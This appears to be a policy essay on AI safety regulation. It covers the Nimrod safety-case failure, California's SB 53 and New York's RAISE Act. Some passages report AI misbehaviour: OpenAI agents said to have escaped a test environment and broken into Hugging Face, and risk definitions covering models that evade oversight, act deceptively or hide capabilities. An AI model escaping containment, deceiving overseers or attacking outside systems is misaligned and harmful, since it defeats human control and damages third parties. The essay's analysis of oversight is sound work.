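On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The Independent reported that a military board of inquiry traced the fire to leaking fuel that had touched a hot-air pipe. The government then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

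Eighteen months before the fire, the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft. The ministry's own rules, not a statute, required one. The requirement was goal-setting, in that the safety case had to show that the aircraft was safe. BAE Systems wrote the safety case with the ministry's Nimrod project team, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The ministry flew the aircraft, helped write the argument that it was safe and decided whether to accept that argument.

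The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes Haddon-Cave, who calls the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" that was full of errors and missed the key dangers. He thought the process was undermined from the beginning by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved therefore had little reason to look hard for ways it might catch fire. He also found that BAE Systems bore substantial responsibility for the failure (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *The Nimrod Review*).

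Years later, as a judge, Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, described a military system that had declined into "paper safety". He wrote that safety cases were too long, obscurely written and assembled from old records, with too little say for the people who operated the equipment. Companies routinely wrote them under contract, and the finished volumes sat on a shelf. He also complained that auditors checked only the process. An auditor who works this way can confirm that every hazard has a signed form without checking whether fuel could reach a hot pipe.

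The neglect had causes besides complacency. In a 2013 speech, published as the Judiciary of England and Wales' *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said that the ministry underwent a major reorganisation and funding cuts between 2000 and 2005, while the safety case was being prepared. The military safety case regime was also new. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* dates it to 2002, a year after work on the Nimrod's safety case began, and adds that industries with much longer experience of safety cases had struggled too.

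Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would no longer start from the conclusion that the equipment was safe. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and "home-grown", meaning written by the organisation that runs the equipment. The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations and set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying. As for penalties, the defence secretary told Parliament that two RAF officers had moved to posts with no responsibility for safety.

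### Planning, scrutiny or publicity

A duty to plan could make people safer in several ways. Managers may discover risks, or cheap remedies, that they had never looked for. A regulator may read the plan and insist on something better. Or the public may learn what the company is doing and put pressure on it.

Bennear's study gives some support to the first of these. Factories in every state reported their releases to the same public inventory, so publicity from that source probably does not explain the extra reductions in the planning states. The planning may not explain them either, because states often offered technical advice or charged fees at the same time, and a new law tends to bring more attention from officials. The study cannot separate these influences from the effect of planning.

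Bui and Kapon found that technical advice reduced releases, but only of chemicals that conventional regulation did not already cover. Fees and penalties for not reporting also changed what factories released, but only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. This is the best statistical evidence that outside scrutiny matters. Bui and Kapon also found that knowledge spread between factories in the same industry, wherever they were. Some plants in Bennear's comparison group may therefore have learned from plants under planning laws, which would mean she understated the laws' effect.

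The value of planning on its own also depends on what the planner finds. Coglianese and Nash explain that firms often overlook changes that would both cut pollution and save money, because searching for them costs something. If a law forces firms to search, they will find such changes and gladly make them. Many conference participants doubted that planning alone would lead firms to make large investments or change their business strategy. An AI developer whose tests give it a reason to delay a release faces this harder kind of decision, because the delay costs money and may help a rival.

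Managers' attitudes may matter more than their procedures. At the same conference, the political scientist Robert Kagan reported that paper mills whose managers were committed to environmental protection performed better than mills whose managers complied reluctantly. If that commitment caused the better performance, a law that requires a document will achieve little where managers lack it. The Nimrod team, for example, had a document and an adviser but did not seriously question whether the aircraft was safe.

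The conditions that make management-based rules attractive for frontier AI also make it hard for outsiders to tell a good plan from a bad one. Bui and Kapon's results suggest that companies respond least to penalties when outsiders can't check.

Publicity is the hardest of the three to test. Archon Fung and Dara O'Rourke credit the Toxics Release Inventory with a 45 per cent fall in listed releases between 1988 and 1995, because it gave citizens and campaigners information to act on. But reporting began nationwide at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, and about half of the releases by weight were of chemicals that the Clean Air Act also regulated. Bui and Kapon cite two studies that found strong evidence that the inventory worked and two that found little or none. *Information Disclosure Policy*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, compared states by how they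 used the data. In states that only circulated the figures, factories released fewer pounds of chemicals but the risk to health hardly changed, while the risk fell significantly in states that analysed them.

The Gulf and Nimrod cases cannot settle which explanation is right, because investigators looked only at plans that had failed and not at similar plans that had worked. They do show that a regime with an external standard and someone to approve plans can still let through a useless one. In the Gulf, wider publication might have helped, since any marine biologist who saw the wildlife list would have questioned the walruses. A reader would have needed to know the Nimrod well and have access to it to spot its fuel leak, so publishing the safety case would probably not have helped.

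## California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of frontier AI models to publish their safety frameworks on their websites, follow them, and be truthful about whether they have done so. It relies much more on publicity than earlier planning rules did. The state planning laws of the 1990s let factories keep their plans private, and few people read the oil companies' plans for the Gulf until a spill had begun.

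State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, and reports that Newsom called it a blueprint for other states.

### Which developers and which risks

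The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, are large frontier developers and have the heaviest duties.

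The duties concern catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
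- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers only harm from a single incident, so it would probably exclude a case where criminals used a model to steal $2 billion through thousands of unrelated frauds. It does not count a fall in a company's share price as damage, however large, and it excludes the risk from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

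By January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the act covers, but it cannot change the definitions itself.

### What the framework must describe

The main duty comes at the start of section 22757.12. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters:

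1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments, and the adequacy of the safeguards, when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards
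6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new public report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. setting up internal governance to make sure all this happens
10. managing the risks of the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight.

Developers would have known much of this list from their own frameworks. The Legislature states in the act's findings that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient, and the list should make frameworks somewhat more uniform.

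The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It can make a material change without anyone's approval, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The 30 days appear to run from the change, so a developer could relax a safeguard on 1 March, release a model under the revised framework the next day, and publish both documents on 31 March.

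### Reports, summaries and the duty not to mislead

A framework describes general practice, so the act also requires developers to publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model, no later than the day of release. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. Developers can put all this in the system card, the technical document they usually publish with a new model.

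A developer must publish these reports when it "deploys" a model. The act defines this as making the model available to third parties, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing a report on it.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. The office must provide a way to submit them and keep them secure, but the act does not require it to evaluate them or give it the power to demand the full assessment. Neither the public nor a regulator is therefore in a good position to challenge the developer's judgement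 about models that stay inside the company.

Section 22757.12 also prohibits frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented and followed their frameworks. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

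Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

### Penalties

A large frontier developer is liable for a civil penalty if it does not publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited statement, does not report a critical safety incident, or does not follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, not private citizens or companies (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

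A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that could qualify as a large frontier developer. The total could be much higher if a court counted many violations, but the act does not say how to count them. If a developer skips a required test and then sells the model for six months, that might count as one violation or as one for each day.

The penalty section mentions only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

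SB 53 doesn't provide for inspectors, and it gives no official the power to delay a release or order a developer to stop training a model. The Attorney General would usually have to learn of a breach from the developer's publications, outside critics or someone inside the company.

### Protection for employees

Whistleblowers matter most when a breach leaves no public trace, and the act's rules on them are more detailed than its penalties. The rules protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a danger or a breach of the act, or use contracts or policies to prevent such reports.

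An employee who makes a report must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. If a member of a safety team finds that colleagues skipped a test the framework requires, she can report it as a breach. If she only thinks the framework's tests are too easy, she has to show reasonable cause to believe that this creates a specific and substantial danger, which is harder. A worker on a British nuclear site who doubts a safety case can report it more easily, because ONR treats any safety concern as reportable.

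Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for employees to report concerns anonymously, and send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. Officers and directors must see the reports at least quarterly, except any officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must first show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask for an immediate court order while the case continues, and if she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside the covered group.

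### Whether the act sets an external standard

SB 53 requires a framework to cover all ten listed matters, but it is much less clear that it sets a minimum for the quality of the safeguards. Item 4, for example, only requires the developer to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its own mitigations. On a UK nuclear site, ONR judges whether the safeguards are adequate.

Two developers could both describe how they approach biological risk, as SB 53 requires, and still promise very different things. One might promise that outside biologists will test every model before release, and that it will hold back any model that gives a novice more help with a dangerous pathogen than a search engine would. Another might promise that its own staff will test for biological risks once a year, and that managers will consider the results along with other business factors.

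Suppose two companies each release a model that could help a novice make a weapon. The company with the stricter framework has broken it and may have to pay a penalty, while the other may have complied with its own. Because a stricter framework carries more legal risk, SB 53 gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer modest or vague promises. A developer may still want a stronger framework to reassure customers, recruits or legislators, but the penalties discourage strong commitments.

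There is a serious argument that the act demands more than this. It defines a frontier AI framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document that could not plausibly mitigate anything is arguably not a framework. The penalty section refers to failing to publish a "compliant" document, which implies that some published documents do not comply. The act also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. On this reading, the Attorney General could sue a developer whose framework covered all ten topics with empty statements.

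A court could well accept that argument against an empty framework. The argument would be harder to make against a thin framework such as the second developer's, because yearly tests do mitigate the risk somewhat. To decide that they don't mitigate it enough, the court would need a measure of how much is enough. SB 53 does not state a tolerable level of risk, require developers to do what is reasonable, or ask an agency to publish guidance on the point.

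SB 53 requires a developer to describe how its framework incorporates national and international standards. If detailed standards for testing AI models are eventually established, outsiders will be able to compare a framework with them, much as ONR's inspectors compare a licensee's methods with relevant good practice. But SB 53 lets each developer decide how closely to follow the standards.

The ban on misleading statements comes closer to setting an external standard. If a developer announces that its safeguards reduce a risk to an acceptable level, and no reasonable person who had seen its test results would believe that, the Attorney General could argue that the claim is materially false. A court would then have to consider whether the safeguards work. A cautious developer can largely avoid that scrutiny by describing its safeguards without claiming that they are sufficient.

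The Legislature found that publishing information would not be enough, and that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. If the act required due care, that would be an external standard, because a court would compare the developer's conduct with that of a careful developer. But the phrase appears only in the introductory findings, and no penalty attaches to it. The finding might still help someone who sues a developer for negligence, since the act expressly preserves duties under other laws.

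### What the Legislature left out

The bill's history makes the more demanding reading harder to accept. In February 2024 Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. The Legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it that September. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry.

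After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. The analysis describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", relying on transparency to make developers safe and accountable.

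SB 53 then lost some of its stricter provisions. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier text required an independent audit every year from 1 January 2030. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and sent the Attorney General a summary within 30 days. Legislators removed the audit requirement. The next version also required the developer to describe how it "approaches" matters such as testing procedures, rather than describe them "in specific detail".

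The auditor would have checked whether the developer followed its protocol, not whether the protocol was good, so the audit would not have created an external standard. Removing it mainly made breaches harder to detect. The change of wording matters more to how good a framework must be. Courts often treat such a deletion as a sign that the legislature did not want the stricter rule, and a developer with a vague framework would certainly point to it.

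Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. But not every late change helped the developers. The version that introduced "approaches" also extended the whistleblower rules to smaller frontier developers and to reports of any breach of the act, though it limited those rules to employees whose work involves critical safety incidents.

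Wiener said in February 2026 that audits could return under California's next governor, and that it was too early to judge SB 53, which had been in force for about a month. He was also worried about the federal government. President Trump had issued an executive order in December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

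In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI violated the act when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The dispute was about the meaning of a passage in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI's safety framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the "high" threshold for cybersecurity, but the Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing it.

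OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the passage in the safety report it published with the model. As Fortune describes that report, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work through long tasks without human direction. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring the safeguards for high cyber risk alone.

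Under SB 53, a court would have to settle this by interpreting a document that OpenAI wrote. In contract disputes, judges often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, because that party could have been clearer. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, so a developer may benefit from vague drafting, since it can choose the convenient reading when a release is due.

OpenAI had to do nothing further if its clarification only explained what the framework had always meant. But if the clarification changed what the framework required, it was probably a material modification, and OpenAI would have had to publish an amended framework with a justification. It is not clear that a sentence in a safety report would meet that requirement.

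The good-faith exception would probably not decide the case either. It applies only to statements, so it might excuse OpenAI for claiming to have followed the framework if its reading of the passage was reasonable. The separate duty to comply with the framework has no such exception. If a court preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could still be liable for releasing the model without the safeguards, although its good faith might reduce the penalty.

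The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, so the state's view of the passage is unknown. ONR had approved the plan it enforced against Sellafield Ltd, but no California official had to check OpenAI's framework for clarity before it became binding. Even a clear ruling on the passage would not have settled whether GPT-5.3-Codex was safe to release.

### The first lawsuit, under older laws

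California sued OpenAI later in the year over a different matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He filed the lawsuit on 16 November.

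The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of failing "to comply with its own internal policies". The second accusation resembles a breach of SB 53, which penalises a developer for departing from its framework. But breaking an internal policy breaches SB 53 only if the policy is part of the framework, and many company policies aren't.

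Bonta likely chose the older laws for two reasons. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the July attack, which Wiener called a mistake. The older laws also offer stronger remedies than SB 53, under which Bonta can seek only a penalty. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

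IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the lawsuit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so one defendant would need 400 violations to reach SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. A future case could also combine the two kinds of claim. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 might count as one and let the Attorney General seek a court order.

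In its nuisance claim, California argues that the potential harm from OpenAI's testing outweighs its social value. A court that accepted this would be judging the testing by a standard OpenAI did not write. SB 53 mostly avoids this kind of judgement. But the court's judgement would come only after an attack, perhaps years later. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

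OpenAI had asked for a stronger SB 53 in August, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes two proposals from OpenAI's post. Developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. They would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development so that models could not get round internal controls. An expert who spoke to Fortune (2026) thought OpenAI might partly want to prevent a disaster, but that the request could also protect its lead by hindering competitors.

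Both proposals would set specific requirements for every developer, regardless of what was in its framework. The passages Engadget quotes do not specify who would judge whether the monitoring was good enough.

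## New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's audit law and the 2026 bills

New York came closer than California to setting an external standard for AI developers. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the Legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of disaster. In March 2026 an amendment replaced the whole text with one that closely follows California's SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

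### The text of June 2025

The New York State Senate passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025 by a near-unanimous vote, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such training. Before deploying a model, a company had to implement a written "safety and security protocol", publish a redacted copy, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

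Those duties were largely management-based, but two others went further. The company had to put in place appropriate safeguards to prevent an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and it could not deploy a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The cause had to be a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

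The first RAISE text set an external standard. A developer that promises little in its framework, keeps those promises, and then releases a model that could help a novice make a weapon has probably complied with SB 53. Under the first RAISE text, the state's Attorney General could have sued over the release itself, and the developer could not have defended itself just by showing that it had run every test it promised.

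The ban also covered a developer's internal use of a model, because the text defined "deploy" to include using a model as well as supplying it to others, except for purposes such as training, development and evaluation. A developer that let an unreleased model manage its customer accounts would have been deploying it. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act count only supply to third parties as deployment.

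The Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction, which could have stopped a dangerous release if the Attorney General had learned of it in time. No official would have had to approve the protocol or the model beforehand.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes the ban as strict liability, meaning liability without fault. The wording partly supports this, because the ban did not depend on what the developer knew. But a court deciding whether a risk is unreasonable will usually consider how likely the harm looked and what reducing the risk would have cost. A careful developer that missed a danger no one could have detected would have had a good argument that it had not broken the ban.

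The more practical objection is that the bill did not explain "unreasonable" or tell any agency to do so. A developer might have learned whether a release was lawful only when a court ruled on it, possibly years later. Negligence law puts drivers and manufacturers in a similar position, and British employers have worked under "so far as is reasonably practicable" since 1974. But those employers have had published codes and inspectors to help them, which New York's developers would have lacked.

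The New York State Senate's June 2025 text did not require audits, but its earlier print of the bill would have required each large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's main section. That section contained the duty to have appropriate safeguards and the ban on unreasonable risk, so the auditor would have had to consider whether the safeguards were good enough. The earlier print would also have protected employees who disclosed an unreasonable or substantial risk, even if their employer was obeying the law. Legislators dropped both provisions before the final vote.

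### The amendment of March 2026

Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. According to the law firm Davis Polk, she did so on condition that the Legislature formally pass changes it had agreed with her, which would bring the act closer to California's. Hochul signed this follow-up law, known in New York as a chapter amendment, on 27 March 2026.

The amendment, published by the New York State Senate as S8828, repealed the first text in full. It removed the ban on creating an unreasonable risk, the duties to have appropriate safeguards and keep replicable test records, and the provision for injunctions. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The new text sets no tolerable level of risk and, like SB 53, mentions developers "taking due care" only in its introductory findings.

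In some ways the final act is broader. Its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of 100, and it includes a model that evades its developer's control. The first text also counted harm that someone else caused with a developer's model only if, among other things, the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the other person's conduct was foreseeable as a probable consequence. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither state's law now contains these limits. Their removal matters less than it may seem to, because the final act does not penalise developers for causing harm, and its definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what they must plan for and report.

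The test for a large developer also changed, from spending on training to annual revenue above $500 million. The first text would have imposed full duties on a new laboratory that spends $150 million on training but sells nothing. Under the final act, that laboratory has only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer, such as publishing basic facts about each model, and does not have to write a framework. The act does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

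Much of the rest of the RAISE Act copies SB 53 almost word for word, including the ten matters a framework must cover, the ban on misleading statements and the 30-day deadline for publishing a material change. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. New York left out SB 53's whistleblower rules, so employees of New York developers who raise concerns have to rely on the state's general employment law.

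### Describing a framework "in detail"

California's legislators amended their bill so that developers need only describe how they "approach" each matter, and no longer have to do so "in specific detail". New York moved back towards the stricter wording by requiring a framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" each of the ten matters. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* shows the same words in the codified law as of October 2026.

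A developer might write that it takes a rigorous and scientific approach to biological risk and consults experts where appropriate. This arguably describes an approach, but it hardly describes in detail how the company handles the risk. A reader would expect a detailed description to include which tests the company runs, when it runs them, who interprets the results, and which result triggers which safeguard.

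The difference could matter in court. Both acts penalise a developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document, so New York's Attorney General could sue over a vague framework even if the developer had never broken it. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex centred on a passage in OpenAI's framework that OpenAI itself called ambiguous. Under New York's wording, the Attorney General could argue that a passage with two possible readings on such an important point does not describe anything in detail. The state might then win without proving which reading was right.

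A detailed framework can still be weak, however. A developer could state that two named employees will ask each model a set of 40 questions every January, and that the chief executive will read the results and then decide whatever she thinks best. This would describe the company's method precisely but commit it to almost nothing. Requiring detail therefore doesn't remove the incentive to promise little, which is also present in SB 53.

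New York's wording will probably have some effect outside the state, because large developers are likely to publish one framework for all their American obligations, and it will have to satisfy the most demanding state.

### The office and its money

New York, unlike California, has created an office to run its act. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September 2026. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* adds that department staff who know technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the act, and that more full-time staff would join within months.

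According to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, Gilman had been general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, which sells security and compliance services. The state budget set aside $10.4 million for the staff and computer systems needed to implement the act. The state had not announced the office's eventual size.

DIGIT must review the incident reports that developers send it and consider passing them to the Attorney General. From 2028 it will publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents and any recommendations for changing the act. Developers also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These are due every three months unless DIGIT agrees to a different schedule, whereas California lets developers choose any reasonable schedule. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that, under current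 guidance, each summary is due within 30 days of the end of the quarter.

The act lets DIGIT charge large developers for the cost of administering it, in "pro rata" shares that the act does not define. If the office cost $10.4 million a year and six developers split the bill equally, each would pay about $1.7 million. ONR also charges the companies it regulates. Such fees protect a regulator from the kind of budget shortage that left the Minerals Management Service unable to keep up with deepwater drilling. They also let legislators enlarge the office without using tax money.

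The Attorney General, not DIGIT, sues developers that break their frameworks or mislead the public. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. The maximum penalty for three violations by one developer is $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. The first version of the RAISE Act would have allowed $70 million.

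### A filing that resembles a licence

Section 1428 of the RAISE Act reads much like a nuclear site licence requirement. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with DIGIT, keeps it current, and has paid its share of the office's costs.

But the section, which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* reproduces, requires very little in the statement:

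- the names under which the developer does business
- its main address and its New York offices
- its principal owners, meaning holders of 5 per cent or more of a private company, or 50 per cent or more of a publicly traded one
- three people whom the office can contact.

None of this concerns safety. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of the model or the information changes materially. The section does not provide for DIGIT to approve or refuse a statement, and it lists no grounds for doing so. The developer may operate once it has filed its statement and paid.

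This is similar to a restaurant owner adding her name and address to a city's register of food businesses. The city knows whom to call if customers fall ill, but no one has inspected her kitchen. A British nuclear licensee, by contrast, has to satisfy ONR before it may operate a reactor.

The penalties also suit a filing requirement. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file a statement or correct false information, and can collect any money the developer owes. A full year without a statement would cost $365,000, which is less than seven hours of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

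The section could become stronger in two ways. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could perhaps ask for more than the four listed items, including information about safety. Because section 1428 makes unregistered operation unlawful, the Attorney General might also use other New York laws to ask a judge to stop it. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state may take enforcement action against companies that don't register, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how. Even if the state sued, the developer could end the case by filing the form.

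The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026. Developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, and DIGIT must publish a list of those that have filed.

### How far the office's rules could go

DIGIT's power to make rules could matter more than the statement. Section 1429 lets the office adopt regulations "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office may also consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

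DIGIT could almost certainly use this power to clarify the act. It could define a "material modification" of a framework, or decide what counts as describing something in detail. A regulation might require every framework to name its tests, give the result that triggers each safeguard, and identify the person who makes the final decision. The Attorney General could then sue any developer whose framework left these out. DIGIT could also require developers to send it their frameworks. The first text would have let state officials read an almost unredacted copy on request, but the final act does not.

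DIGIT's power to reject a framework because its safeguards are too weak is much more doubtful. A rule has to implement something in the act, and the act contains no duty to reduce risk to any particular level. The Legislature passed such a duty in 2025 and repealed it in 2026. New York's courts are also wary of agencies that settle questions the Legislature has left open. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down smoking restrictions that a public health council had adopted after legislators repeatedly failed to agree on a bill. The council had broad power to protect public health, but the court held that it had made policy decisions that belonged to the Legislature.

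DIGIT would be in a stronger position than the council in one respect, because the Legislature has already required frameworks and DIGIT would only be adding to that requirement. DIGIT could also argue, as California's Attorney General might under SB 53, that an empty document is not a framework. A court might accept a modest minimum standard on that basis, but it would probably not accept a general power to approve frameworks.

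A less direct route may be legally safer. DIGIT could require each developer to publish its reasons for believing that its safeguards are sufficient, a publication requirement of the kind mentioned in section 1429. A cautious developer could then no longer escape the ban on misleading statements by making no claim about sufficiency. The published reasons would be a little like a nuclear safety case, except that no regulator would have to accept them before the developer went ahead.

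By late November DIGIT's guidance dealt with practical matters such as registration and filing dates. Hochul had said in September that she would explore ways to build on the act. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that she said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Such a rule would be prescriptive, and it would go so far beyond reporting and publication that it would probably need a new statute.

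### The researchers at Binghamton

The closest New York has to a body that judges safety frameworks is a university centre with no legal powers. Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research on 10 November 2026 at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). According to her announcement in SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026), more than 80 researchers will test advanced AI systems and evaluate safety frameworks, using the computers of Empire AI, a $500 million public-private project. The interim directors are Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University.

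Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital and will work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks. This could ease the shortage of expertise that makes advance review difficult, because DIGIT's lawyers could ask scientists who do not work for the developer whether a biological test is any good.

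The centre's main weakness is its limited access to information. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that it can study only what companies disclose publicly, and that the RAISE Act will not solve this for unreleased models. If the researchers conclude that a framework is poor, DIGIT cannot order the developer to improve it, but the office could mention the problem in its annual report, and customers and journalists might notice. The Toxics Release Inventory gives some reason to expect an effect, since it did more good in states that analysed the figures. But any state could download the factories' data, while much of the important information about an AI model never leaves the company.

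### Outside checks in Illinois, New York and California

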